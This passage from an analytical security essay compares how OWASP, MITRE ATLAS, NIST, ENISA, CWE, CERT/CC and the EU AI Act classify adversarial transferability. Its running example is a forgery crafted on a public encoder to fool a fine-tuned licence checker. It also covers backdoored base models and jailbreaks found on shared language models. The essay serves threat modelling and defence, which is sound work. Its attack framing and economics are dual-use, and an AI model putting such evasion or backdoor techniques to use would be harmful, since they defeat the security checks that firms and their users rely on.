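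The case is hard to classify because the attacker acts before the firm downloads the model and intends to harm its users, as in tampering, but the weights could be identical to those from an honest supplier. Inspecting them would reveal nothing, and anyone else with a copy could carry out the same attack. This would count as natural transfer under a threat model based only on the file, but the release would count as part of an attack under one based on the supplier's intentions.

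The boundary between this case and tampering is also not sharp. An attacker could train twenty models normally and publish the one whose adversarial examples transferred best. Nobody would have planted anything in that model, but the attacker would have chosen it for its weakness. If the attacker instead changed the training to make that weakness worse, the model would be closer to those of Gloaguen and colleagues. Those models also have no trigger in the input, but the researchers deliberately altered the weights to cause harm later.

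## How security taxonomies classify transfer

Security teams often start a threat model from a published list of threats or weaknesses, so they tend to adopt its wording in their own risk register. Some of these lists classify transfer as an attack, others classify it as a method that attackers use, and others include only the weakness that makes it possible. This is partly because the lists have different purposes, since a list of what attackers do wouldn't include a property and a list of weaknesses wouldn't include an attack.

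### OWASP's "transfer learning attack"

*OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10* (Singh, Bhure and van der Veer, 2023) lists "transfer learning attack" as entry ML07:2023. OWASP volunteers wrote the list for developers, machine learning engineers and security specialists. It defines the entry as an attack in which someone trains a model for one purpose and later "fine-tunes it on another task" to make it misbehave.

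Read literally, this describes an attacker who does both the pretraining and the fine-tuning, so there is no victim. In the example that follows, the victim is a security firm that uses face recognition to verify identities. The attacker trains a model on manipulated pictures of faces and transfers its "knowledge" to the firm's system. The system then starts using the attacker's model and makes mistakes that let the attacker in.

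The example in ML07 leaves out how the attacker's model gets into the firm's system, the step that would make this a supply chain problem. It also ends with the attacker showing the system a manipulated picture of their own face and being accepted as a legitimate user, so a reader who skims it could mistake ML07 for an entry on evasion.

The risk chart in the ML07 entry describes the attacker as someone with access to the training data or to pretrained models, which includes the stranger, since anyone can download the public encoder. But the attacker must also be willing to compromise the integrity of the data or the models, and the stranger compromises neither. ML07 therefore covers tampering and narrowly excludes what the stranger does.

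The forged licence belongs under ML01, Input Manipulation Attack, in which an attacker deliberately alters input data to mislead a model. The entry gives two examples, a picture of a cat altered so that the model classifies it as a dog and network traffic disguised to get past an intrusion detector. Neither example involves a surrogate model, and the entry does not mention transfer. A firm that files the licence under ML01 classifies it correctly but won't learn from the entry that the attacker could have prepared the image on a public model.

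### The 2023 review of the list

Rob van der Veer, one of the list's lead authors, also found ML07 hard to follow. In a February 2023 review of a draft, van der Veer wrote, "I don't understand exactly how the presented scenario should work." Van der Veer recognised only one version, in which someone obtains a pretrained model that an attacker has altered, and said that it matched the entry's description. The review was posted in the group's Slack channel, and shsingh copied it to *fix*, an entry in the project's issue tracker.

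The review does not address whether ML07 also covers adversarial examples prepared on an unaltered base model. Evasion comes up only in the comments on ML01, where Van der Veer asked whether the list needed a separate entry for "model evasion", used in the review to mean black-box input manipulation, or should keep one entry for all manipulated inputs. The later draft by Singh and colleagues has a single entry. If the group had added a second one, transfer-based evasion would probably have gone there, because the attacker cannot inspect the target.

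The group did adopt some of the comments. Van der Veer suggested renaming ML01, then called "Adversarial Attack", because researchers also use "adversarial" for data poisoning and for copying a model. The later draft uses the new name, but Security Boulevard's summary, *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (August 2023), still uses the old one. Two threat models may therefore use different names for ML01.

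Other comments had less effect. Van der Veer asked whether model skewing, ML08, was the same thing as data poisoning, ML02, and the later draft keeps both. The overlap is worse for tampered base models. A backdoored encoder could reasonably go under four entries, and the sample ratings that Singh and colleagues give these entries differ a great deal:

| Entry | What the attacker does | How easy it is to exploit | How easy it is to detect |
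|---|---|---|---|
| ML02 Data Poisoning Attack | Manipulates the training data | 3 (moderate) | 2 (difficult) |
| ML06 AI Supply Chain Attacks | Modifies or replaces a library or model that the system uses | 5 (easy) | 5 (easy) |
| ML07 Transfer Learning Attack | Passes on unwanted behaviour through a model that others train further | 5 (easy) | 1 (difficult) |
| ML10 Model Poisoning | Manipulates the model's parameters | 5 (easy) | 3 (moderate) |

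If the firm copies the ratings in the charts, a backdoored encoder will be rated easy to detect under ML06 but will get the worst rating for detection under ML07. The gap may exist because the ML06 example is a modified software package, not a model. Singh and colleagues warn that each chart is only a sample based on its own example. The ML07 chart is a good reason to take that warning seriously, because it describes the attack both as one that people can carry out "with relative ease" and as one that requires a high level of technical expertise.

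### A draft that others already cite

The OWASP list is still a draft. Singh and colleagues label their text version 0.3 and say they modify it frequently. OWASP (2023) called the list a draft in the project's wiki in August 2023, and the official OWASP page still carries that notice. A threat model that cites ML07 should therefore give the version as well as the number.

Other organisations have built on the draft anyway. FINOS's *OWASP ML Security Top 10*, a reference page in an AI governance framework for financial firms, lists four of the ten entries: data poisoning, supply chain attacks, transfer learning attacks and output integrity attacks. It omits ML01, so a bank that used only those four would have no category for the forged licence, though it could still record a tampered encoder.

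People also disagree about what kind of thing the list contains. Seven of the ten entries have "attack" in their names. Singh and colleagues call them the top ten security issues and say the list also covers situations without an attacker, such as poor security hygiene. Security Boulevard calls the entries vulnerabilities, and FINOS calls them risks. The charts give each description some support, because every chart has separate columns for the attacker, the weakness and the impact. For ML01, the attacker is someone who knows deep learning and image processing, and the weakness is the model's limited ability to classify images accurately, so an entry titled "attack" also records a vulnerability.

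### Evasion and tampering in the AI Exchange

Van der Veer also founded the AI Exchange, a longer OWASP guide that includes *2. Input threats* and *3. Development-time threats*. The guide sorts threats mainly by when the attacker acts, so it covers transfer-based evasion and transfer learning attacks on separate pages.

OWASP classifies entry 2.1.3, "Transferability-based evasion", as an input threat. It says that input threats occur when an attacker crafts inputs to a deployed system for malicious ends, so the entry describes an attacker's action. In the entry, OWASP cites transferability as the reason the attacker can hope that examples made on a surrogate will work on the target.

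The entry's list of surrogates includes similar models, stolen copies, copies the attacker bought or downloaded, and replicas made by copying the target's answers, but not the target's own base model. The base model is not a copy of the target, because it lacks the private head and perhaps some retrained weights. It also may not do a similar task. The firm's public encoder, for example, cannot sort licences at all. OWASP expects transfer to work because similar tasks lead to similar decision boundaries, while the stranger relies mainly on shared weights. The opening case still fits the entry well enough, because the definition does not depend on the list being complete and also allows an "approximation" of the target. But a firm that only checked whether anyone sells a similar model would miss its most exposed component.

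Entry 2.1.3 covers attackers with no knowledge of the target. Entry 2.1.4 covers attackers with partial knowledge, but it could also cover an outside attacker because it too allows for surrogate models. The two entries overlap when the attacker knows which base model the target came from, and a threat model can cite both.

The next entry, 2.1.5, covers evasion after data poisoning, in which an attacker triggers a backdoor. OWASP says the vulnerability here is "not a natural property of the trained model, but a manipulated one". OWASP thus uses both disputed terms, "vulnerability" and "property", for the same thing. In this usage, a weakness that nobody planted is both a natural property of the model and a vulnerability that an attacker exploits through evasion.

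"Transfer learning attack" appears on the other page, under entry 3.1.3, "Supply-chain model poisoning". OWASP describes an attacker who manipulates a third-party model that a victim then unknowingly uses or trains further. OWASP calls this a transfer learning attack only if the victim trains the model further, so the name depends on what the victim does afterwards. For example, if an attacker publishes a backdoored licence checker and one firm runs it unchanged while another fine-tunes it, only the second firm has suffered a transfer learning attack.

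This agrees with the altered-model reading in van der Veer's review and fixes the main defect of ML07, because it describes how the model reaches the victim. However, the two names are still easy to confuse. The AI Exchange calls transfer-based evasion a "transferability attack" in one place and a "transfer attack" in another, and both look similar to "transfer learning attack". The page on tampering also discusses transferability in the evasion sense, since its countermeasures to poisoned data include a method of blocking the transfer of adversarial examples between models.

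The OWASP guide cites only research papers for transferability-based evasion, which gives readers little help in finding the equivalent entry in other taxonomies. Its entry on data poisoning, by contrast, refers to seven other lists and reports, including those of MITRE, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA.

### OWASP's list for language models

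The new OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, which many developers of chat assistants will turn to first, has no category named after transfer, evasion or surrogate models. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced the list on 2 September 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* summarises the ten categories, which run from prompt injection, in first place, to improper output handling.

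Tampered base models fit two of the categories, supply chain risks and data and model poisoning. Jailbreaks that an attacker developed on a base model are harder to classify. The nearest category is prompt injection, but it describes what the malicious text does to the assistant, not where the attacker developed it. A firm that uses only this list could plan for jailbreaks without checking whether attackers can download the model its assistant came from.

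### Transfer as a technique in MITRE ATLAS

*ATLAS* (2020), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, is a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. It is written from the attacker's point of view throughout, with tactics defined as attackers' goals and techniques as the ways of reaching them. MITRE still updates it, and the current version in late 2026 is 2026.07.

MITRE ATLAS lists transfer-based evasion as Black-Box Transfer (AML.T0043.002), one of five sub-techniques of Craft Adversarial Data. The others are white-box optimisation, black-box optimisation, manual modification and backdoor trigger insertion. MITRE calls surrogate models "proxy models" and says that if they are close enough to the target, adversarial examples made on them "should generalize from one to another". Transferability is thus a condition for the technique to work and has no entry of its own.

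MITRE also splits the attack into more steps than OWASP does. The opening case would take at least four entries:

1. The stranger downloads the public encoder (Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Models, AML.T0002.001).
2. The stranger uses it as a stand-in for the firm's model (Create Proxy AI Model: Use Pre-Trained Model, AML.T0005.002).
3. The stranger alters the forged licence on that copy (Craft Adversarial Data: Black-Box Transfer, AML.T0043.002).
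4. The stranger uploads the licence, and the firm's model accepts it (Evade AI Model, AML.T0015).

The firm can observe only the last of these. MITRE treats attack preparation as a separate tactic, AI Attack Staging, and notes that attackers can do some of it offline, where it is hard to mitigate. In this scheme, Black-Box Transfer alone is not yet a successful attack. Steps 1 to 3 would still have happened if the stranger had made the altered licence but never uploaded it.

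Under Acquire Public AI Artifacts, MITRE says that artefacts containing pieces of the production model can be used directly to craft adversarial data. This describes a shared base model better than anything in the AI Exchange, because a frozen public encoder is such a piece. If the firm has retrained the encoder, the downloaded version is no longer part of the production model, and the catalogue's entry on proxies describes the case better.

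MITRE also grades how far each technique has progressed in practice. It grades Black-Box Transfer as "Demonstrated" and the use of a pretrained model as a proxy as "Feasible", the lowest grade in use. Manual modification, in which the attacker changes the input by hand through trial and error, is "Realized", the highest grade. These grades agree with the evidence on actual fraud, where attackers mostly used masks, cropping and blurring. Supply chain attacks through a model (AML.T0010.003) are also "Realized", and MITRE notes that victims most commonly use such models for fine-tuning. A firm that ranked its risks by these grades would put a tampered encoder above an adversarial example made using an untampered one.

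MITRE applies Black-Box Transfer, like the rest of Craft Adversarial Data, only to predictive AI, meaning systems such as classifiers. Attacks on language models have their own entries. MITRE says in the LLM Jailbreak entry (AML.T0054) that attackers may use a model's weights to search for prompts, but it lists no sub-technique for prompts prepared on one model and used on another.

MITRE comes closest to describing inheritance between language models in its entry on access through an interface, AML.T0040. It notes that many systems rely on the same models and so "share the same vulnerabilities", and that an attacker can find a jailbreak on the shared model and then try it on other products. MITRE describes the shared weakness as a vulnerability here, although the entry is part of a catalogue of attackers' techniques. However, the passage is about products that run the same model and does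 not mention fine-tuned versions.

### Broader uses of the term in NIST, Berryville and ENISA

Three reports from public bodies and researchers describe transfer in ways that cut across the OWASP and MITRE entries.

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, covers transfer in its chapter on evasion. The section heading refers to transferability, a property of attacks, but the text describes transfer as a method for attackers who cannot inspect the target. The taxonomy classifies tampering with models separately, as model poisoning, which it groups with supply chain attacks for generative AI. It offers shared terminology and is not binding.

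The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a US research group, used the term "transfer learning attack" in 2020, three years before the OWASP draft, and gave it a wider meaning. Its analysis of 78 risks ranked the attack fourth in its top ten. The entry covers both an attacker who uses a widely available pretrained model to devise attacks that also work on a private fine-tuned version, and the risk that the base model is itself a Trojan, with hidden behaviour its users do not expect. Two people who learned the term from Berryville and the AI Exchange respectively could therefore agree that a firm should guard against transfer learning attacks but have different attackers in mind.

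ENISA came closer to treating the shared base model as a weakness. Its 2021 report, *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, lists threats together with the vulnerabilities that enable them. One vulnerability listed for evasion is the use of a widely known model that an attacker can study. This classifies the attacker's action as a threat and the firm's choice of model as a vulnerability. ENISA also advises using models from which attacks transfer less easily, which implies that transferability varies between models.

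A taxonomy can also treat transfer as a property of many kinds of attack. Researchers study whether adversarial examples, poisoned data, backdoors and model-stealing methods carry over to other systems. Demontis and colleagues, for example, examined the transfer of both evasion and poisoning attacks. A taxonomy built this way would include transfer in the description of each attack and would not need to list it as a separate attack.

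### Registers of weaknesses, standards and law

Registers of weaknesses describe flaws in products rather than attackers' actions. In MITRE's register, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), entry CWE-1039 covers products that use machine learning or a similar mechanism to recognise images, sounds or other complex inputs, but do not properly detect or handle inputs altered to fool them. The forged licence can therefore appear in both MITRE catalogues without conflict, because ATLAS classifies the stranger's action as a technique, while CWE classifies the failure of the firm's system to detect or handle the forgery as a weakness.

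Under CWE-1039, the fault lies in the whole product, so a firm could fix it without changing the model, for instance by having a clerk check doubtful uploads. The entry does not specify the source of the altered input, so it applies equally to an attacker who has the target's weights and to one who has only the public encoder.

In 2020, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, published vulnerability note VU#425163 on models trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. CERT/CC calls these models' openness to forced misclassification "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and says that an adversary who can interact with such a model can always fool or manipulate it. It adds that some attacks need only minor or indirect interaction.

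Most vulnerability notes concern a particular product, whose supplier can fix the flaw. But by CERT/CC's reasoning, the public encoder, the firm's licence checker and nearly every other neural network have the same vulnerability. Anyone who wants to record the forged licence as a vulnerability can cite the note, but the firm can't use it to judge whether its choice of base model made things worse, because the note doesn't distinguish models with a public relative from models without one.

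Formal standards are less useful so far. OWASP notes that ISO/IEC TR 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, does not explicitly discuss adversarial inputs, and that ISO/IEC standards do not yet cover adversarial training. ISO/IEC 27090 is meant to give guidance on security threats to AI systems, but it was still a draft in 2025, so a threat model that cites it should identify the version.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it refers to transfer only by implication. Article 15(5) applies to high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines by use. It requires measures, where appropriate, against several kinds of attack, including tampering with pretrained components used in training ("model poisoning") and inputs designed to make a model err ("adversarial examples" or "model evasion"). The article presents these measures as ways to address "AI specific vulnerabilities", so it describes the general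 problem as one of weaknesses and the specific examples as attacks.

The EU AI Act covers adversarial examples regardless of how the attacker made them, so a company could not escape its duty under the Act by arguing that the weakness came from its supplier's base model. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems start later, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

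### The entries compared

The table compares each entry with the three senses of "transfer". "Evasion" means transfer-based evasion, and "tampering" means a transfer learning attack in the AI Exchange's sense.

| List | Term | What kind of thing it is | Which sense it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning list by Singh and colleagues, draft 0.3 | ML07 Transfer Learning Attack | Attack | Tampering |
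| The same list | ML01 Input Manipulation Attack | Attack | Evasion, without mentioning transfer |
| AI Exchange by OWASP | 2.1.3 Transferability-based evasion | Input threat | Evasion, with transferability as the reason it works |
| AI Exchange by OWASP | Transfer learning attack, under 3.1.3 | Development-time threat | Tampering |
| LLM list by the OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026 | No entry for transfer | Risk | Tampering, under supply chain risks or poisoning |
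| ATLAS by MITRE, version 2026.07 | AML.T0043.002 Black-Box Transfer | Sub-technique | Evasion, for predictive AI only |
| The same catalogue | AML.T0010.003 Model | Sub-technique of supply chain compromise | Tampering |
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | Transferability of attacks | Method of evasion | Transferability and evasion |
| Berryville Institute, 2020 | Transfer learning attack | Risk | Evasion and tampering |
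| ENISA report, 2021 | Use of a widely known model | Vulnerability that enables evasion | The weakness behind evasion |
| CWE | CWE-1039 | Weakness in a product | The weakness behind evasion, without mentioning transfer |
| CERT/CC, 2020 | VU#425163 | Vulnerability in an algorithm | The weakness behind evasion |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Model evasion; model poisoning | Attacks that exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities | Evasion and tampering, without mentioning transfer |

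## Deciding whether transfer is a property, a vulnerability or an attack

A firm can label transfer by applying the standard security definitions. It can't go by the most common label in published taxonomies, because they classify different things. Under the security definitions, using transferability to fool someone's system is an attack, but transferability itself is not. Whether transferability is a vulnerability depends on the system as well as the model.

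### The standard definitions

NIST's *Glossary* collects definitions from the institute's own publications and from a US government glossary for national security systems. The table paraphrases one definition of each term and applies it to the identity case.

| Term | Definition | In the identity case |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through an information system | A forger might get a false licence accepted |
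| Vulnerability | A weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that a threat source could exploit or trigger | The firm's model accepts some forgeries that anyone could prepare on the public encoder |
| Attack | An attempt to gain unauthorised access or to compromise a system's integrity, availability or confidentiality | The stranger uploads the altered licence |
| Technique | A detailed description of how an actor pursues a goal | Preparing the licence on a surrogate and using it against the firm's model |

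The glossary often gives several definitions of one term, and the choice can change the answer. NIST's *threat* entry covers circumstances as well as events, so even the existence of a public encoder that shares weights with the firm's model could count as a threat. Its *attack* entry includes the definition in the table, which requires only an attempt, and another that requires a threat to have had an impact. If the firm's model rejects the forged licence, the stranger has carried out an attack under the first definition but not the second. ISO's information security vocabulary (2018) also defines an attack as an attempt. None of these definitions of *attack* covers a tendency that exists even when nobody is doing anything.

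The definitions in NIST's *vulnerability* entry vary more. One is "a condition that enables a threat event to occur", which would cover the weakness that the firm's model shares with the public encoder. Another is an error, flaw or mistake in software, which arguably would not cover it, because the encoder may contain no programming error. NIST warns against treating the glossary's definitions as "official" or "preferred", so a threat model should state which ones it uses.

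CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. This definition, which *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring and Householder, 2021) adopts, is the most useful one for this question. The firm has such a policy because it doesn't want to accept forged licences. A hobbyist who uses the same encoder to sort holiday photographs has no comparable policy, so only the firm has a vulnerability, even if both models misclassify the same altered images.

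A vulnerability also does no harm by itself. IEEE notes that someone must have both the ability to exploit it and a way to reach it. If the firm's own staff scanned every licence from the original card, the stranger could not submit an altered file, so the risk would be much lower even though the model would be just as vulnerable.

### Arguments for calling transfer a property

Transfer can exist when nobody acts. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) supports this with a theorem about two classifiers, f and h, and a generator g that produces images from random inputs z. The theorem assumes that the classifiers rarely disagree:

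P(f(g(z)) ≠ h(g(z))) ≤ δ

The theorem gives a lower limit on the probability that one small change to an image fools both classifiers. This limit is only 2δ below the corresponding limit for fooling a single classifier, where δ is the fraction of images on which the two disagree. If they disagree on 1% of images, the limit is 2 percentage points lower. The theorem involves no attacker, but it proves only that such changes exist, not that anyone can find them.

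This is a good reason not to call transferability an attack, but it doesn't count against calling it a vulnerability, because vulnerabilities normally exist before anyone exploits them.

The evidence also does not support calling transferability inherent in every model. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites experiments suggesting that adversarial examples do not always transfer, even between models that are both susceptible to them. The image jailbreaks that failed to transfer between vision-language models are further evidence. Some susceptibility to adversarial examples may be unavoidable, but how well they transfer depends partly on choices that suppliers and users make.

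Researchers also differ on what has the property. Papernot and colleagues called transferability a property of adversarial examples, while Demontis and colleagues define it as the ability of an attack to work on a different model. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites Ilyas and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial vulnerability is a property of the dataset. These views are compatible, because a transfer rate depends on the attack method, the surrogate, the target and the data behind both models. The firm controls only some of these, so if a register calls transfer "a property of the licence checker", readers could wrongly conclude that the firm can remove it alone.

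A more practical argument is that no single fix removes the weakness. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard catalogue of software flaws, is meant to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", whereas any model may be open to adversarial inputs. It compares the model to a database under SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into input such as a web form. The database works as designed, and the application that passed the commands on is at fault.

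CERT/CC reached the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. In its 2020 note on neural networks, it reported no specific practical solution to forced misclassification but still classed it as a vulnerability, so the lack of a fix doesn't settle whether a flaw is a vulnerability. NVIDIA's argument also concerns which flaws should get a CVE number, a narrower question than which weaknesses a firm should record.

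The database comparison is also flawed because a developer can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data, but an altered licence contains no separate command. According to OWASP's *Input threats*, detecting unusual inputs often fails against evasion because attackers design adversarial examples to resemble normal inputs. The application can still limit the damage, but it can't filter out these inputs as reliably as it can prevent SQL injection.

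NVIDIA also asks whether an issue is specific enough to one model that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. For adversarial examples in general, the answer is no, but it is less clear for a named base model. If researchers published a strong attack on one public encoder, the firm could check whether its licence checker came from that encoder and retest the checker. A CVE number would help the firm do this, even without a patch to install.

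One could also argue that transfer is a property because a separate entry for it would count the same harm twice. Accepting a forged licence harms the firm in the same way however the forger prepared it. *Beyond Boundaries* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how the overlap can arise. Its table of attack types lists "transferable attack" alongside evasion, backdoors and five others, but the paper defines it as a "meta-concept" that covers many kinds of strategy, so the forged licence would belong in two rows.

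A firm that lists transfer separately from evasion risks counting some attacks twice, but it can avoid this by making sure the two entries don't overlap. Suppose it expects six accepted forgeries a year, three of them prepared on a surrogate model. Listing all six under evasion and those three again under transfer would give a total of nine. The firm can instead list three under transfer and three under other forms of evasion, which gives the correct total and lets each entry have its own controls.

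### Arguments for calling transfer an attack

Many controls against evasion make it hard to search for a successful input. OWASP estimates that an attacker with no knowledge of the model needs thousands of queries. In its example, 10,000 queries at one per minute would take about a week, which gives the defender time to notice. An attacker with a surrogate model can do the whole search on the surrogate. OWASP therefore removes three controls from its list for transfer-based evasion: limiting the query rate, looking for suspicious series of inputs, and hiding confidence scores.

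The difference in controls justifies a separate entry for transfer, but it doesn't turn the underlying property into an attack. A practitioner could reasonably conclude from it that transfer must be a distinct attack, though OWASP doesn't make that argument. Whether these controls apply depends on how the attacker prepares the input. OWASP removes the same three controls for evasion after data poisoning, where the attacker already has a trigger and doesn't need to search for one.

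Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that transfer is a doubtful tool for attackers who can't risk a failure, because it is hard to predict whether a particular example will transfer.

That is a good reason to lower the estimated likelihood for a cautious forger, but an unreliable attempt is still an attempt. A forger who can try repeatedly also has better odds. If each altered scan had a 20% chance of success and the results were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be

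1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Similar scans may fail together, so the true figure would probably be lower. The stranger also knows more than a black-box attacker, because they can use the public encoder to measure how far an alteration moves the features. Zheng and colleagues found that such measurements helped predict success on fine-tuned models.

Another argument for the attack label is that one effort can reach many victims. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* warns that an adversary could, in principle, fool different classifiers with a single perturbation. Reaching many victims can make an attack profitable. Suppose it costs 10,000 euros to develop a method for one public encoder, an accepted forgery earns 500 euros, and the method works on 40% of the systems built from that encoder. With one forgery per system and no other costs, the attacker expects to earn 200 euros per firm and breaks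 even at 50 firms. Firms too small to attract a dedicated attacker could therefore still be targeted.

A shared base model makes an attack more likely and increases the total damage it could do, but the shared weakness is not itself an attack.

The supplier's role supports calling the inherited weakness a vulnerability. According to the abstract of the SoCal Linux Expo talk, the danger may come from a model an organisation inherits rather than the one it trains. One could similarly argue from this that transfer belongs with supply chain attacks, but an honest supplier hasn't attacked anyone. The supplier may still share responsibility for the weakness, especially since adversarial training of the base model can make its fine-tuned versions harder to fool.

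The best argument for the attack label is that some attackers optimise their perturbations to transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) counts this kind of optimisation as a form of attack, and describes an adversarial example attack as a game in which the attacker gains whatever accuracy the defender loses. Because the optimisation is deliberate, "attack" is the right word for transfer-based evasion.

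Even so, the attacker is improving transfer, which can occur without any such effort. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) similarly treats transferability as a reason an attack works, not as the attack itself. In its account, transferability strengthens an attack by allowing people to succeed with limited knowledge of a system or limited access to it.

### Testing the labels on four cases

Each label on its own leaves something out in at least one of these cases.

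| Case | "Property" alone | "Attack" alone | Under the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester at the firm discovers by accident that images altered for the public encoder also fool the licence checker | Correct, but omits the risk to the firm | Wrong, because nobody tried to cause harm | A vulnerability but no attack |
| The stranger alters a forged licence on the public encoder and uploads it | Omits the stranger's action | Correct, but omits the weakness that remains afterwards | A vulnerability and an attack |
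| Someone plants a backdoor in the encoder before the firm downloads it | Misleading, because somebody created the weakness on purpose | Correct, but easy to confuse with transfer-based evasion | An attack on the encoder, a vulnerability in the checker, and another attack if someone uses the trigger |
| Someone publishes an untampered encoder as bait, planning to attack the firms that use it | Correct about the file, but omits the plan | Premature if nobody has yet tried to fool a system | A threat and a vulnerability at first, then an attack when someone submits an altered input |

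The accidental case would be different in the live system. Suppose a researcher posts an altered licence online as an illustration, and a trainee at the firm uploads it by mistake. If the system accepts it, the firm has had an incident but not an attack. Several of NIST's definitions of vulnerability include weaknesses that someone triggers by accident as well as those that someone exploits.

When the stranger acts deliberately, people may disagree about when the attack begins. Downloading a public encoder is normal among honest users, and altering the licence is preparation. The upload is the first step that is clearly an attempt against the firm, and the only one the firm can see, so it is the most practical step to treat as the start of the attack.

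Backdoors are the easiest case to classify. NVIDIA, which otherwise opposes CVE numbers for models, accepts that deliberately backdoored weights may deserve one, because such weights are a specific artefact that people can track.

The bait case is the hardest to classify. One of NIST's definitions of attack covers any malicious activity that attempts to disrupt or degrade a system, and a broad reading might include publishing the encoder. But nobody can determine the publisher's intentions from the file alone, so it is clearer to record the publisher as a threat source and reserve "attack" for an attempt to fool a system. The firm can still replace the encoder before anyone makes such an attempt.

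### How far the software library comparison works

Software developers already deal with inherited weaknesses. Suppose the firm opens uploaded images with an open-source library, and a bug in one version lets an attacker take over the server with a specially made file. Security people would call the bug a vulnerability and sending the file an attack, whether the firm wrote the faulty code or inherited it. That is a good reason to use the same terms for weaknesses inherited from base models.

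The comparison also shows why lineage records are useful. NIST's glossary describes public databases that list vulnerabilities by software version, so a firm can look up the versions it uses. A firm that knows which base model it started from could similarly look up attacks on that model if researchers published them.

However, a library's supplier can often fix the bug and release a new version, which users can install without rewriting their own software. No known patch removes every adversarial example from an encoder. Even if the supplier releases a more robust encoder, the firm usually has to fine-tune and test its model again.

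The version number is also less informative for a model than for a library. A library bug may be unreachable in some products, but the faulty code is usually unchanged, whereas fine-tuning can alter what the model inherited. Ban and Dong's attack on a single ResNet-101, for example, nearly always worked after fine-tuning on one task but rarely after fine-tuning on another. A firm that knows the base model therefore knows that it should test for transfer, but not what the result will be.

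Secrecy also helps less than it does with a library bug, where a researcher can often keep the details private until a patch is ready. Withholding one adversarial image offers little protection, because anyone with the encoder can search for another. In the cases it knew of, CERT/CC estimated the effort needed at between seconds and weeks of computing on ordinary hardware.

These differences make inherited weaknesses hard to catalogue. Spring and Householder explored what would happen if flaws in machine learning algorithms and individual trained models received CVE numbers. An entry for the algorithm would cover almost every neural network, and an entry for only the public encoder would miss the models fine-tuned from it. A useful entry would have to name the base model and warn that exposure varies among the models derived from it.

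### A middle position

The definitions support a position that uses all three labels:

- Transferability is a property of a combination of models and attack methods.
- Reusing a base model that outsiders can obtain creates an exposure, which is a vulnerability if it lets someone violate the system's security policy.
- Transfer-based evasion is a technique for exploiting that exposure, and using it against a system is an attack.

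*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) separates the property from the attack, describing transferability as a phenomenon that several attacks exploit. The vulnerability concerns fine-tuning most directly. It is also part of the firm's design, because choosing a base model is a design decision, and CERT/CC notes in its guide to disclosing vulnerabilities that they can arise as early as the design phase.

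This position is harder to explain than a single label, and many registers have only one field for the type of risk. It also adds a vulnerability to the register that the firm may never be able to close, which can frustrate managers who expect every entry to end with a fix. Almost every model fine-tuned from a public base could qualify, so a large organisation might end up with hundreds of nearly identical entries, the kind of noise NVIDIA warns about.

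The firm can reduce that noise by recording the exposure for each system rather than each model, and only for systems where outsiders can submit inputs and a wrong answer would matter. It still has to decide how much transfer is acceptable. That threshold depends on what a forged licence would let someone do, so the firm can't get it from a definition.

### What the label changes in practice

The label matters most for the risk register. Cox and Bunzel argue that organisations increasingly have to quantify adversarial risk, and that existing methods leave gaps for transferred attacks, especially when there are many possible surrogates. This supports giving transfer its own line, or at least its own scenario under evasion. For the licence checker, the entry could look like this:

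| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The checker comes from a public encoder, on which outsiders can prepare adversarial examples |
| Threat | A forger gets a false licence accepted |
| Technique | Transfer-based evasion |
| Likelihood | Only for forgeries prepared on a surrogate, with other evasion in a separate entry |
| Controls | Only those that still work when the attacker makes no test queries |
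| Owner | The team that chose and fine-tuned the encoder, with a named contact at the supplier |

A firm that recorded transferability only as an inherent property would have no work to assign. It might ask its security team to watch for suspicious queries if it recorded only a "transfer attack", but the attacker never needs to make those queries.

Disclosure is less straightforward. People who find a vulnerability normally tell the supplier, but CERT/CC notified no vendors about its 2020 note because the problem was generic. CERT/CC also said that vendors tend not to reveal which machine learning algorithms they use. The note's severity fields are blank, with a base score of 0, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding that the problem is harmless. A tester who finds strong transfer from a named encoder at least knows which supplier to contact. The supplier may not know who has fine-tuned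 the encoder, so it might have to publish a warning to reach them.

Legal and contractual duties may depend on different definitions. A contract might require the firm to report "vulnerabilities", "incidents" or "attacks", and the label in the firm's own register doesn't determine what those words mean in the contract. The firm should record separately what it found, whether anyone used it against a live system, and what happened.

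The choice of label can also distort incident counts. If a laboratory test produces 600 altered scans that fool a copy of the model, the firm has found one vulnerability, not suffered 600 attacks. If a stranger uploads ten altered licences and one gets through, the firm could report ten attempts, one successful attempt or one campaign. Each figure is reasonable if the firm states what it is counting. One of NIST's definitions of an incident includes events that only potentially endanger a system, so a failed upload could also count as an incident.

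Counts of transfer-based evasion will be unreliable because the firm sees the uploaded image but usually not how the forger made it. A detector may flag the image as adversarial without showing whether the forger used the public encoder, another surrogate or queries from several accounts. The firm should count the event as evasion and name the technique only if it has evidence.

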